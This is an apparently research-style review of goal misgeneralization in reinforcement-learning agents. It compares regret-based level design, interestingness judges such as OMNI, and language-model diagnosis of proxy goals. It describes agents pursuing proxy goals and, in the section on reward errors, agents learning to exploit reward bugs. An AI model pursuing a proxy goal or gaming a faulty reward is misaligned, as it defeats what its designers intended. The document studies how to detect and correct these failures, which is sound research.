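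The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors and the agent has no way to tell which. The best policy for each level opens the right door, so an agent that has to guess has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5. The level chooser can keep picking these levels even though the agent can't learn anything more from them. The agent could also have a regret of up to 0.5 in an ordinary maze without raising its worst-case regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that learning does stall this way, and proposed a refined objective under which the agent keeps improving on other levels.

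Picking the levels with the lowest return fails badly when some levels are impossible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in two of their mazes, and the agents did not become competent on any kind of level. In most runs in the corner maze, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels that the method stored for training, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner.

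### Replaying and editing levels

Nobody can compute the worst distribution exactly, so practical methods keep a store of high-regret levels and update it during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods, each storing up to 4,096 levels.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) introduced robust prioritized level replay (robust PLR). In about two thirds of its rounds, the method draws new levels from the ordinary training distribution and estimates the agent's regret on them without training the agent. In the other third, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. It stores the levels with the highest estimated regret.

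After each round of training, ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also copies the levels the agent has just used, makes small random edits to the copies and stores those with high estimated regret. In the original experiments, replacing the edited levels with an equal number of extra random levels made ACCEL do worse than PLR.

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiments, ACCEL made twelve edits to each copy. In the corner maze, an edit could add or remove a wall or change where the agent starts, but it could not move the cheese. ACCEL therefore couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but it could make many variants of any distinguishing level it found. If one level in 10,000 is distinguishing, robust PLR can find each one only by chance, while ACCEL can fill its store with variants of the first few.

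### Estimating the best possible return

The agent's own return is easy to measure. The best possible return is not, because it depends on a policy that nobody has. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways to fill the gap. The weaker estimate uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level:

$$\hat G(\pi;\theta)=\hat V_{\max}(\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$$

The stronger estimate uses an exact solver. In the corner maze, the solver finds the shortest path to the cheese, and if that path has $d$ steps, the best return is $\gamma^{d-1}$. In Keys and Chests, it checks all 21,600 orders in which an agent could collect three keys and open three chests. Such solvers exist only for simple environments, so this estimate represents what better methods might achieve in future.

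The table compares scores for an agent that heads for the corner. The scores count every success as a return of 1 and ignore the discount for time.

| Maze | Success rate $p$ | True regret | Estimate from best run | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, sometimes reached by accident | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Cheese elsewhere, never reached | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
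| Cheese cut off by walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is the difficult case because an agent that follows the proxy perfectly never finds the cheese, so its record contains no sign that it could have done better. The estimate from the best run is then the same as it would be for an impossible maze. The learnability score $p(1-p)$ has the same weakness, which *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a problem for any level that is difficult but feasible. Both scores depend on the agent sometimes reaching the goal by accident.

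Luck can inflate the estimate, as it inflates $p(1-p)$. In the earlier example of a game that picks the winning door only after the agent has chosen, every choice has a true regret of zero. But the agent's best run earned 1, so the estimate stays at 0.5. This problem didn't arise in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, where the same actions always have the same result.

Regret estimates have caused trouble in ordinary training too. Rutherford and colleagues found that the common ones track the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so agents spend much of their training on levels they have already mastered. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, proposed an estimate that doesn't need a successful run. It uses the agent's value function $V$, its own prediction of future reward, and compares the most promising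 moment of a run with the prediction at the start:

$$\text{Regret}\ \ge\ \max_t\left[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^t V(s_t)\right]-V(s_0)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$. The inequality holds if the environment is deterministic and the predictions are accurate. Overoptimistic predictions can give impossible levels a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. This suits their aim of finding hard levels, but it would again fail to pick out the maze in the third row.

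Another option is to train a second agent and use its return in place of the best possible return, as the 2020 system did. The comparison exposes a proxy goal only if the second agent has not learned the same proxy goal.

### Results in the three mazes

In the corner maze, every regret-based method trained agents to go to the cheese when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed about 10%. ACCEL with the exact solver did well in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Robust PLR with the weaker estimate was generally the least reliable of the regret-based methods, although it improved on domain randomization in many cases.

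The methods succeeded by giving the agent more practice on distinguishing levels, which in almost every setting made up a larger share of the chosen levels than of the original distribution. This also made the agents less sensitive to how the maze looked. Unlike domain randomization, the regret-based methods did about as well when the agent's input repeated the dish's position several times.

Regret-based training took about twice as long in the two simpler mazes because estimating regret requires extra attempts. The extra computation probably doesn't explain the results, because in the dish maze, when distinguishing levels were very rare, domain randomization with more than seven times as many training steps still did worse than most regret-based methods.

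These results fall short of the theorem's worst-case guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one policy from each training setup in a single maze, with the cheese placed in each of 122 positions. Policies from the stronger methods reached the cheese in more positions, but some policies still missed it in certain positions.

The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the weaker estimate did worse than domain randomization. The distinguishing levels have so few chests that an agent seldom opens many by chance. Its best run is then far below the best possible result, so the estimate of its regret is too low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage, since it makes more of whichever levels have high estimated regret. ACCEL succeeded with the exact solver.

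They also tested training distributions with no distinguishing levels. Robust PLR can't help here because it only replays what the distribution contains. ACCEL can't help either if its edits leave the cheese in the corner. When the edits could put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels under either estimate and prevented goal misgeneralization.

Creating distinguishing levels is not enough if the method can't keep them. In another version of the edits, each edit moved the cheese to a random place with the same small probability as in the training distribution, and otherwise returned it to the corner. This version could create distinguishing levels, but it did worse than the version that never moved the cheese, because most edits to a distinguishing level put the cheese back in the corner.

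Someone therefore has to let the cheese's position vary, though they don't have to know that it matters. A designer can list everything that might vary in a small maze, but the list is much longer for a large simulation or a program written by a language model, and the important item is easier to miss.

### Language models as level editors

A language model could write the edits. On OMNI-EPIC's moving bridge, for example, an agent can memorize the timing of the segments. The model could read the program and propose starting the segments at another point in their cycle, changing the colours or moving the end platform. The training system would then try the agent on each edited program and keep those with high regret. If the agent had memorized the timing, changing the starting point would make it fall. New colours would produce high regret only if the agent relied on the old ones. The model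 wouldn't have to guess what the agent had learned, as long as at least one of its edits exposed it.

*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) left language-model teachers out of its experiments, partly because their curricula depend on prompting rather than on a targeted search for the agent's weaknesses. Regret could guide such a search, but most systems that use language models to write levels score the levels in other ways. DiCode, for example, uses $p(1-p)$.

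*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a method close to choosing levels by regret. GPT-5.2 writes several modified versions of an environment, and the system keeps the one with the lowest return. To avoid impossible levels, COvolve restricts the model to hand-written functions that ensure a solution exists. If some policy can always succeed on every level, the best success rate is always 1, so the level with the lowest success rate also has the highest regret. However, someone has to write the functions for each new domain. The paper suggests minimax regret as a more principled way to control difficulty.

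*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes *eva*, an earlier system that combines language-model editing with a regret estimate, for prompts instead of mazes. A language model answers each prompt several times and a reward model scores the answers. The estimated regret is the gap between the best score and the average (or, in one version, the worst). A language model then writes variations on high-regret prompts, and Ye and colleagues compare this to editing high-regret levels. *Eva* raised Gemma 2 9B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 51.6% to 60.1% with one training algorithm and from 52.6% to 62.4% with another.

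These results concern the quality of answers, not which goal the model pursues. The estimate also shares a weakness with the one based on an agent's best run. If every answer to a prompt contains the same mistake, the scores will be similar and the model will seem to have little to learn from that prompt.

Hints may fill this gap. In *Environment Duels*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had nine language models write small interactive programs, each with a private hint. Other models then tried every program with and without the hint. The difference in success rates, which they call hint lift, resembles regret, with the hinted attempt used in place of the best policy. A solver with a proxy goal might fail every time on its own but succeed after a hint about what the program rewards, and the hint lift would expose the failure. This method requires an agent that can understand hints, and the maze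 agents could not.

Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B on programs written by four of the models and tested it on other benchmarks. It gained the most on average (2.0 points) from programs by the model whose hints had helped it most (a lift of 17.5 points), and the least (0.1 points) from programs by the model whose hints had helped it least (a lift of 5 points). The comparison covers programs from only four models. Each lift comes from about 40 pairs of attempts, so the difference between the highest and lowest lifts is about five attempts.

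A large hint lift can also indicate a faulty program. In one level, none of the nine models succeeded without the hint and eight succeeded with it, but two auditing models and a manual review found the level invalid. More generally, a hint can contain information the agent had no way to discover, such as which door is the right one. The lift is then high, but training can't reduce it.

According to Jin and colleagues, SPADE (August 2026) already trains an environment designer on the difference between hinted and unhinted returns. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends regret-based methods to choose tasks and levels together. Its version of ACCEL edits both, and performance fell significantly without either kind of edit. The paper also notes that high-regret levels need not be diverse, so a store of them may contain many versions of the same difficulty.

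### Errors in the reward

All these methods need a correct reward, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong, particularly on rare levels. The risk is greater when a language model writes the reward, as in OMNI-EPIC.

Choosing levels by regret could make such errors worse. Suppose that on one level in a thousand, a bug lets the agent collect a large reward without doing the task. An agent trained on randomly sampled levels would seldom see that level. Regret-based selection would favor it, because the bug raises the best possible return and so gives an agent that does the task as intended high regret there. If the agent exploits the bug once by accident, even a regret estimate based on its best run will rise, and the system will replay and copy the level until the agent has learned the exploit.

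## Does an interestingness judge pick the variation that breaks proxy goals?

No published experiment seems to have measured goal misgeneralization in an agent whose tasks came from an interestingness judge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that related methods, which choose levels for their diversity or learnability, "have not been studied in the context of goal misgeneralization". They expect these methods to help only to the extent that they increase training on distinguishing levels. The same should hold for an interestingness judge, but whether a judge would increase that training has to be inferred from how existing judges work and from experiments on other kinds of training.

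### The information behind a verdict

The judge in OMNI is given descriptions of tasks, and the judge in OMNI-EPIC is also given their code. Neither is given a recording of the agent or any other evidence of how it succeeds.

Suppose two agents have trained on the same mazes, all with the cheese in the corner. The first has learned to go to the cheese and the second to go to the corner. Both succeed every time, so the judge gets the same prompt for both and, apart from randomness in its answers, picks the same next task. Only the second agent needs a maze with the cheese somewhere else. The judge might still pick such a maze, perhaps because it looks new or because the earlier mazes leave the agent's goal unclear, but its choice can't depend on which goal the agent has learned.

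*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for training that fits more than one goal. It proves that such training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Someone has to compare the intended goal with a rival goal to notice the ambiguity, but the OMNI judges compare tasks with other tasks.

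If an agent passes a task in OMNI-EPIC by following a proxy, the task enters the archive as learned, and later tasks build on it. People who watched videos of the robot disagreed with OMNI-EPIC's success checks more than a quarter of the time, but a better check would still pass an agent whose proxy led it to the goal. For example, an agent that heads for the corner and finds the cheese there has reached the cheese, and a person would agree.

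An agent can even fail many distinguishing levels and still have a good record. In the kitchen experiment, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4 that the agent did a task well if its success rate was above 60%. Take an agent that succeeds on every ordinary level and on 5% of distinguishing levels, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels in the task. The agent passes the threshold if

$$1-0.95\,\alpha>0.6,\quad\text{or}\quad \alpha<0.42$$

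By that standard, the agent would do the task "well" even if 40% of its levels showed that it was ignoring the goal.

### Variations that look trivial

Faldor and colleagues give "kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions" as an example of environments that an agent can learn from but that are not meaningful. In CoinRun, however, variation in position helped agents learn the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization.

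Keys and Chests is similar. Its training and test levels contain the same kinds of objects and differ only in how many of each there are. OMNI's standard example of a boring task is an old task with a new number. "Open the chests in a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests" is almost the same text as "open the chests in a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests".

The comparison is inexact because the number in "collect 9 wood" is part of the goal, while the numbers of keys and chests describe the level. A capable model might well work out that spare keys are worthless when chests are scarce, so the second maze tests something new. But it would have to reason about what an agent could have learned from the first maze, and a request for interesting tasks doesn't require that.

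A good reply to this objection is that OMNI's labels apply to tasks, not to the layouts of levels, which both Crafter and BabyAI vary from episode to episode. In BabyAI, Zhang and colleagues also treated "go to a blue ball" and "go to a red key" as the same task when sampling, so the judge could not have removed one colour or kind of object and kept the others.

OMNI would presumably treat CoinRun as one task, "get the coin". The judge's label for that task would not change the share of levels where the coin is moved. Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to run right even though their layouts varied, and a judge's approval of the task would not have changed those layouts.

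The reply is weaker for OMNI-EPIC, where one program defines both the task and its levels. If a program moves the ball before every attempt, the judge accepts or rejects that variation as part of the task. But suppose the program keeps the ball in a fixed place, and the model later writes a second program that differs only in where the ball starts. The judge compares the two programs and would probably reject the second as a minor variant, even though an agent could learn the same thing from the pair as from the single program that moves the ball. In practice, GPT-4o rejected so few tasks that it might have accepted the second program anyway.

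### What one label does to rare levels

The labels would matter a great deal if someone split a maze task into "reach the cheese in the corner" and "reach the cheese somewhere else" and let the judge label both. Suppose that both have equal learning progress, and that a fraction α of the levels are distinguishing. OMNI multiplies the weight of boring tasks by 0.001, so the share of practice on distinguishing levels becomes

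$$\alpha'=\frac{\alpha\,m_d}{\alpha\,m_d+(1-\alpha)\,m_o}$$

where $m_d$ and $m_o$ are the multipliers for distinguishing and ordinary levels. If distinguishing levels start at 10% and the judge finds only them boring, their share falls to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.001}{0.1\times 0.001+0.9}\approx 0.011\%$$

If they start at 0.1% and the judge finds only them interesting, their share rises to

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.999\times 0.001}\approx 50\%$$

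| Share before the labels | Only distinguishing levels boring | Only distinguishing levels interesting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.011% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.00001% | 9.1% |

With ordinary random sampling, agents needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing in two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes and about 1% in the third. One wrong label could therefore turn a training set with just enough distinguishing levels into one with far too few, while a right label could make a training set sufficient even if only one level in 1,000 was distinguishing. Unequal learning progress would have little effect on this, because OMNI's learning-progress weights usually differ by much less than a factor of 1,000.

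The effect is smaller if there are many separate descriptions and the judge's labels are mixed. Suppose 10% of the tasks are distinguishing, and the judge finds 20% of those interesting but 40% of the others. The share of practice on distinguishing tasks then falls only to about 5%:

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.2}{0.1\times 0.2+0.9\times 0.4}\approx 5.3\%$$

If the judge's choices are unrelated to whether a task is distinguishing, the share doesn't change on average. The extreme results in the table occur only if the judge consistently treats the moved cheese as trivial or consistently treats it as new.

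Nobody seems to have checked which of these a language model would do. Testing this would take little compute, since someone could describe levels from the three mazes to a judge and record its labels without training an agent.

### Four measures of the same agent

The alternatives to a judge's label are the measures of learning and regret from earlier sections. The table compares these measures for an agent that follows a proxy and whose success rates have stopped changing, at 100% on ordinary levels and 5% on distinguishing ones. It assumes that every level is solvable and a success is worth 1. In the last column, the system keeps a single record for a task in which 10% of the levels are distinguishing.

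| | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Both in one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate $p$ | 1 | 0.05 | 0.905 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.086 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Interestingness judge | Depends on the description | Depends on the description | Depends on the description, with the task listed as one the agent does well |

Only regret is high where the agent goes wrong. The judge might happen to favour the distinguishing levels, but its label doesn't depend on the agent's 5% success rate on them unless the system tracks those levels as a separate task.

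The learnability score $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475 on distinguishing levels, about a fifth of its maximum. While the agent is still learning other things, a method like that of Rutherford and colleagues would select levels with success rates near 50% instead. Once the agent has mastered everything else, the distinguishing levels have the highest score left, and the method would start to select them.

This depends on whether the 5% is the agent's chance of success on each distinguishing level or the share of those levels it always solves. In the first case, repeated attempts will sometimes include a success. In the second, the agent always reaches the cheese on one level in 20, because the cheese lies on the way to the corner, and never reaches it on the other 19. Then $p(1-p)$ is zero on every level, even though the true regret is still 1 on each of those 19.

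Learning progress is zero because nothing is changing, so it can't start the correction, but it could speed one up. Suppose the agent's success rate on distinguishing levels has begun to rise, and OMNI's faster average of that rate is 10% while its slower one is 5%. If OMNI tracks these levels separately, its formula gives a high score of 0.18 (leaving out the adjustment for random play). If it tracks them together with the ordinary levels, the same improvement raises the overall rate only from 90.5% to 91%, and the score is below 0.001.

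A judge that proposed "reach the cheese when it is not in the corner" as a new task would therefore help by supplying the levels and giving them their own record.

### Different goals in the same room

The best argument for an interestingness judge is that it selects tasks with different goals, and a proxy that works for one goal can fail for another in the same world. Faldor and colleagues describe a task in which a robot kicks a ball at a moving target. A second task could use the same world but reward the robot for steering the ball around the target and penalise it if the ball touches the target. A policy that always drives the ball at the target would pass the first task but fail the second.

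Suppose a room has cheese by the right wall, a chest by the left wall, a key at the top and a door at the bottom, and the agent has a separate task to reach each one. "Always go right" then succeeds at only one of the four tasks. A judge looking for new kinds of task would probably approve all four, although it might call small changes to any one of them boring. Nobody would have to identify "always go right" as a possible proxy beforehand, which is an advantage because people often fail to anticipate which variation matters.

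Varying the tasks can break a proxy goal only if one policy trains on all of them, as in OMNI. OMNI-EPIC trains a specialist for each task, so a specialist that always goes right can do its own task perfectly and is never trained on the other three.

The objects also have to move between attempts. A single policy needs an instruction that specifies the task, and if nothing in the room moves, it can learn where to go for each instruction, such as right for "cheese" and left for "chest". It then succeeds at all four tasks without learning what the objects look like. If the four objects swap places at random, this policy's success rate drops to 25%. In OMNI's kitchen experiment, the agent trained on a single floor plan, so it could have learned where the fridge was instead of how to recognize one.

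New kinds of task can therefore rule out a proxy that the agent applies to everything, but not one that it applies only under a particular instruction. In Keys and Chests, for example, a judge might accept "reach the exit without picking up any keys" as a new challenge. An agent trained on both this task and the original chest task could learn to avoid keys when told to and still collect too many when told to open chests. Training on levels of the chest task with plenty of keys would correct that directly. The new task would help only if the agent applied something it learned there about keys to the chest task, which is plausible for a neural network but not guaranteed.

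Training on more varied goals can also leave an agent with more proxies. In Brown and Young's mazes, old goals persisted through later training, and agents trained on goals with more colours and shapes went on to pursue more kinds of objects. The room with four objects should discourage this, because the cheese is still there when the task is to reach the chest, and an agent that goes for the cheese wastes time.

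Of the existing experiments, the one in BabyAI comes closest to meeting all these conditions. OMNI trained one policy there, gave it instructions in words, and used rooms with several objects in random places. But Zhang and colleagues measured the agents' average success rate and the number of tasks they learned, which don't show whether OMNI's agents were less likely to pick up proxy goals than agents trained with learning progress alone. The agents also learned very few tasks, which leaves few skills to test.

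### Using interesting tasks to find failures

A different system provides some evidence on whether asking for interesting tasks exposes problems that nobody listed. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one language model, the scientist, to write tasks that probe another, the subject. The method is similar to that of the two OMNI papers, which Clune also worked on. Given earlier tasks, the scientist writes a new one in code, along with a way to score it, and revises it based on how the subject does. A judge then compares the revised task with the five most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is "interestingly new".

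In the main experiment, GPT-4o filled both roles. Over 5,000 rounds, the judge accepted 1,330 tasks. People surveyed found 92% of the tasks they saw clear and valid. Lu and colleagues list success rates for 25 groups of tasks, which imply that GPT-4o failed 143 of the 1,330, or 11%. It failed 45% of the advanced mathematics tasks and 30% of the puzzles, but none of the tasks on legal texts, recipes or metaphors. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, since a language model graded the more open-ended answers and tended to be slightly too generous.

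Lu and colleagues don't report how often a failure was surprising, because their attempts to measure surprise didn't work. People marked about 37% of tasks as surprising, which was too many to be useful. When the model predicted which tasks people would find surprising, it sometimes picked trivial successes and missed failures that Lu and colleagues found surprising. They chose the examples by hand instead. The system recorded 11% of tasks as failures, so surprising failures can't be more common than that and are probably much rarer.

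Some of the hand-picked failures are striking. Asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. A less clear example asked it to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o didn't make the replacement, and Lu and colleagues present this as a failure to carry out the last step. But capitalizing the words had already turned "dog" into "Dog", so a literal search for "dog" would find nothing to replace. Putting the replacement first would have distinguished between the two explanations, though it would look like a trivial change to the task.

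More unusual tasks did not expose a larger share of failures. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, 2,873 tasks passed the judge, more than twice as many as with GPT-4o. Many were exotic, such as tasks on quantum-inspired biology or languages for alien species. GPT-4o failed about 10% of them, slightly less than its failure rate on its own tasks. When GPT-4o wrote tasks for the weaker Llama 3 8B, Llama failed 25%. The failure rate therefore seems to have depended more on the subject's ability than on how imaginative the tasks were, although exotic tasks are also harder to grade.

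These results give limited support to the case for interestingness judges. A language model that looks for interesting new tasks can find weaknesses in many areas without a human-written list. But Lu and colleagues did not compare their judge with another way of choosing tasks, which might have found the same weaknesses. Their prompt also contains a specific request for tasks that could reveal surprising failures, and OMNI's does not. The failures they describe are mostly failures of ability. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the subject was pursuing the wrong goal, or train it on the tasks it failed.

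The judge here is told whether the subject succeeded at the new task, and its prompt lists this among the factors to consider. The same information would be useful in a system like OMNI-EPIC, where the judge gives its verdict before the agent has tried the task. If the agent made a few attempts first, the results could show that an agent with a perfect record fails when the ball moves half a metre, and the new position would no longer look trivial to the judge.

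### Asking what else could explain a success

A more direct approach is to ask the model what else could explain the agent's success, rather than which task is interesting. Most systems that adapt training to an agent's weaknesses start from failures. In *TRACE* (2026), a language model builds training environments for another model, using a prompt with blanks for what the other model "currently does wrong", what it should do instead, and examples of the failure. If an agent succeeds by following a proxy, there is nothing to put in the first blank.

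*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) describes a similar method for agents that search for objects in simulated scenes. The method finds features of the environment that correlate with the agent's failures and builds new training environments around them. If the simulator sometimes put the cheese away from the corner, the method could identify the cheese's position as the cause of the failures, even if a person would find that feature dull. If the cheese were always in the corner, there would be no failures to analyse.

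In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) report the experiment that comes closest to a direct test of this question. They trained an agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze, with the cheese in or near the upper right corner, and paused training after 50 million steps. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo a text version of the mazes and the agent's paths. They told it that training seemed to be working and asked for settings in which the agent would fail to reach the cheese despite having succeeded in training.

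In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the training mazes did not separate the cheese from its location, even though it solved only 10% of the mazes itself.

The 80% figure should be treated with some caution. The reply that Nait El Barj and Sautory print lists the position of the cheese second among eight possible problems, which also include moving walls, larger mazes, new starting points and fake cheeses. They followed up only on the position, which they already knew was the problem from Langosco and colleagues' work. Someone without this knowledge would have had to test all eight. GPT-4's training data may also have included descriptions of this maze, since it is a well-known example.

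They then tried to correct the agent without changing its training levels, since some applications don't allow such changes. They ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of attempts, and trained a reward model on its preferences. For the last third of training, the agent returned to its original mazes with this new reward. They tried ten sizes for the region where the cheese could appear during training. For seven of them, the agent did better than an ordinary agent in tests where the cheese could be anywhere.

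It did no better when the cheese had always been in exactly the same corner. GPT-4 could identify the problem, and the reward model could penalize going to an empty corner, but the corner was never empty in these mazes. A correct diagnosis can help the agent only if the agent also trains on mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

An open-ended system that can write its own levels could supply them. For each task the agent has mastered, it could follow these steps:

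1. Give a language model the task's code and some of the agent's successful attempts, and ask which other goals would have led to the same success.
2. For each rival goal, have the model write a level in which the rival and the intended goal lead to different places.
3. Run the agent on these levels and record where it goes.
4. Train the agent on the levels where it follows the rival.

Langosco and colleagues did the first three steps by hand when they made CoinRun's end wall permeable to find out whether their agent was heading for the wall or just running right. The test needs few attempts, because an agent with a 5% success rate on distinguishing levels fails a single attempt 95% of the time. A failure could also mean that the new level is too hard, so the third step records where the agent goes. If it walks straight past the cheese to an empty corner, it can cross the maze and is heading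 for the corner.

A wrong guess wastes only a few attempts, but the list has to include the right one. If each query had an independent 80% chance of naming the real problem, two queries would both miss it only 4% of the time, but in practice a model that misses something once is likely to miss it again. Some proxies are also hard to put into words, especially when an agent learns from camera images and relies on a texture or shadow that people don't notice. Choosing levels by regret doesn't require anyone to name the proxy, but it can only use variation that the training system already produces.

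The question could also be part of an interestingness judge's prompt. OMNI-EPIC's prompt lists five ways for a task to be interesting. A sixth could be that the task would show whether the agent had learned the intended goal of an earlier task or only a proxy for it. GPT-4o already sees the code, so it would have most of the information it needs. Lu and colleagues come close to this by having the scientist check whether agents "can get a successful score in an unintended manner", but that check covers only the scoring of the new task, not what the subject may have learned from earlier ones.
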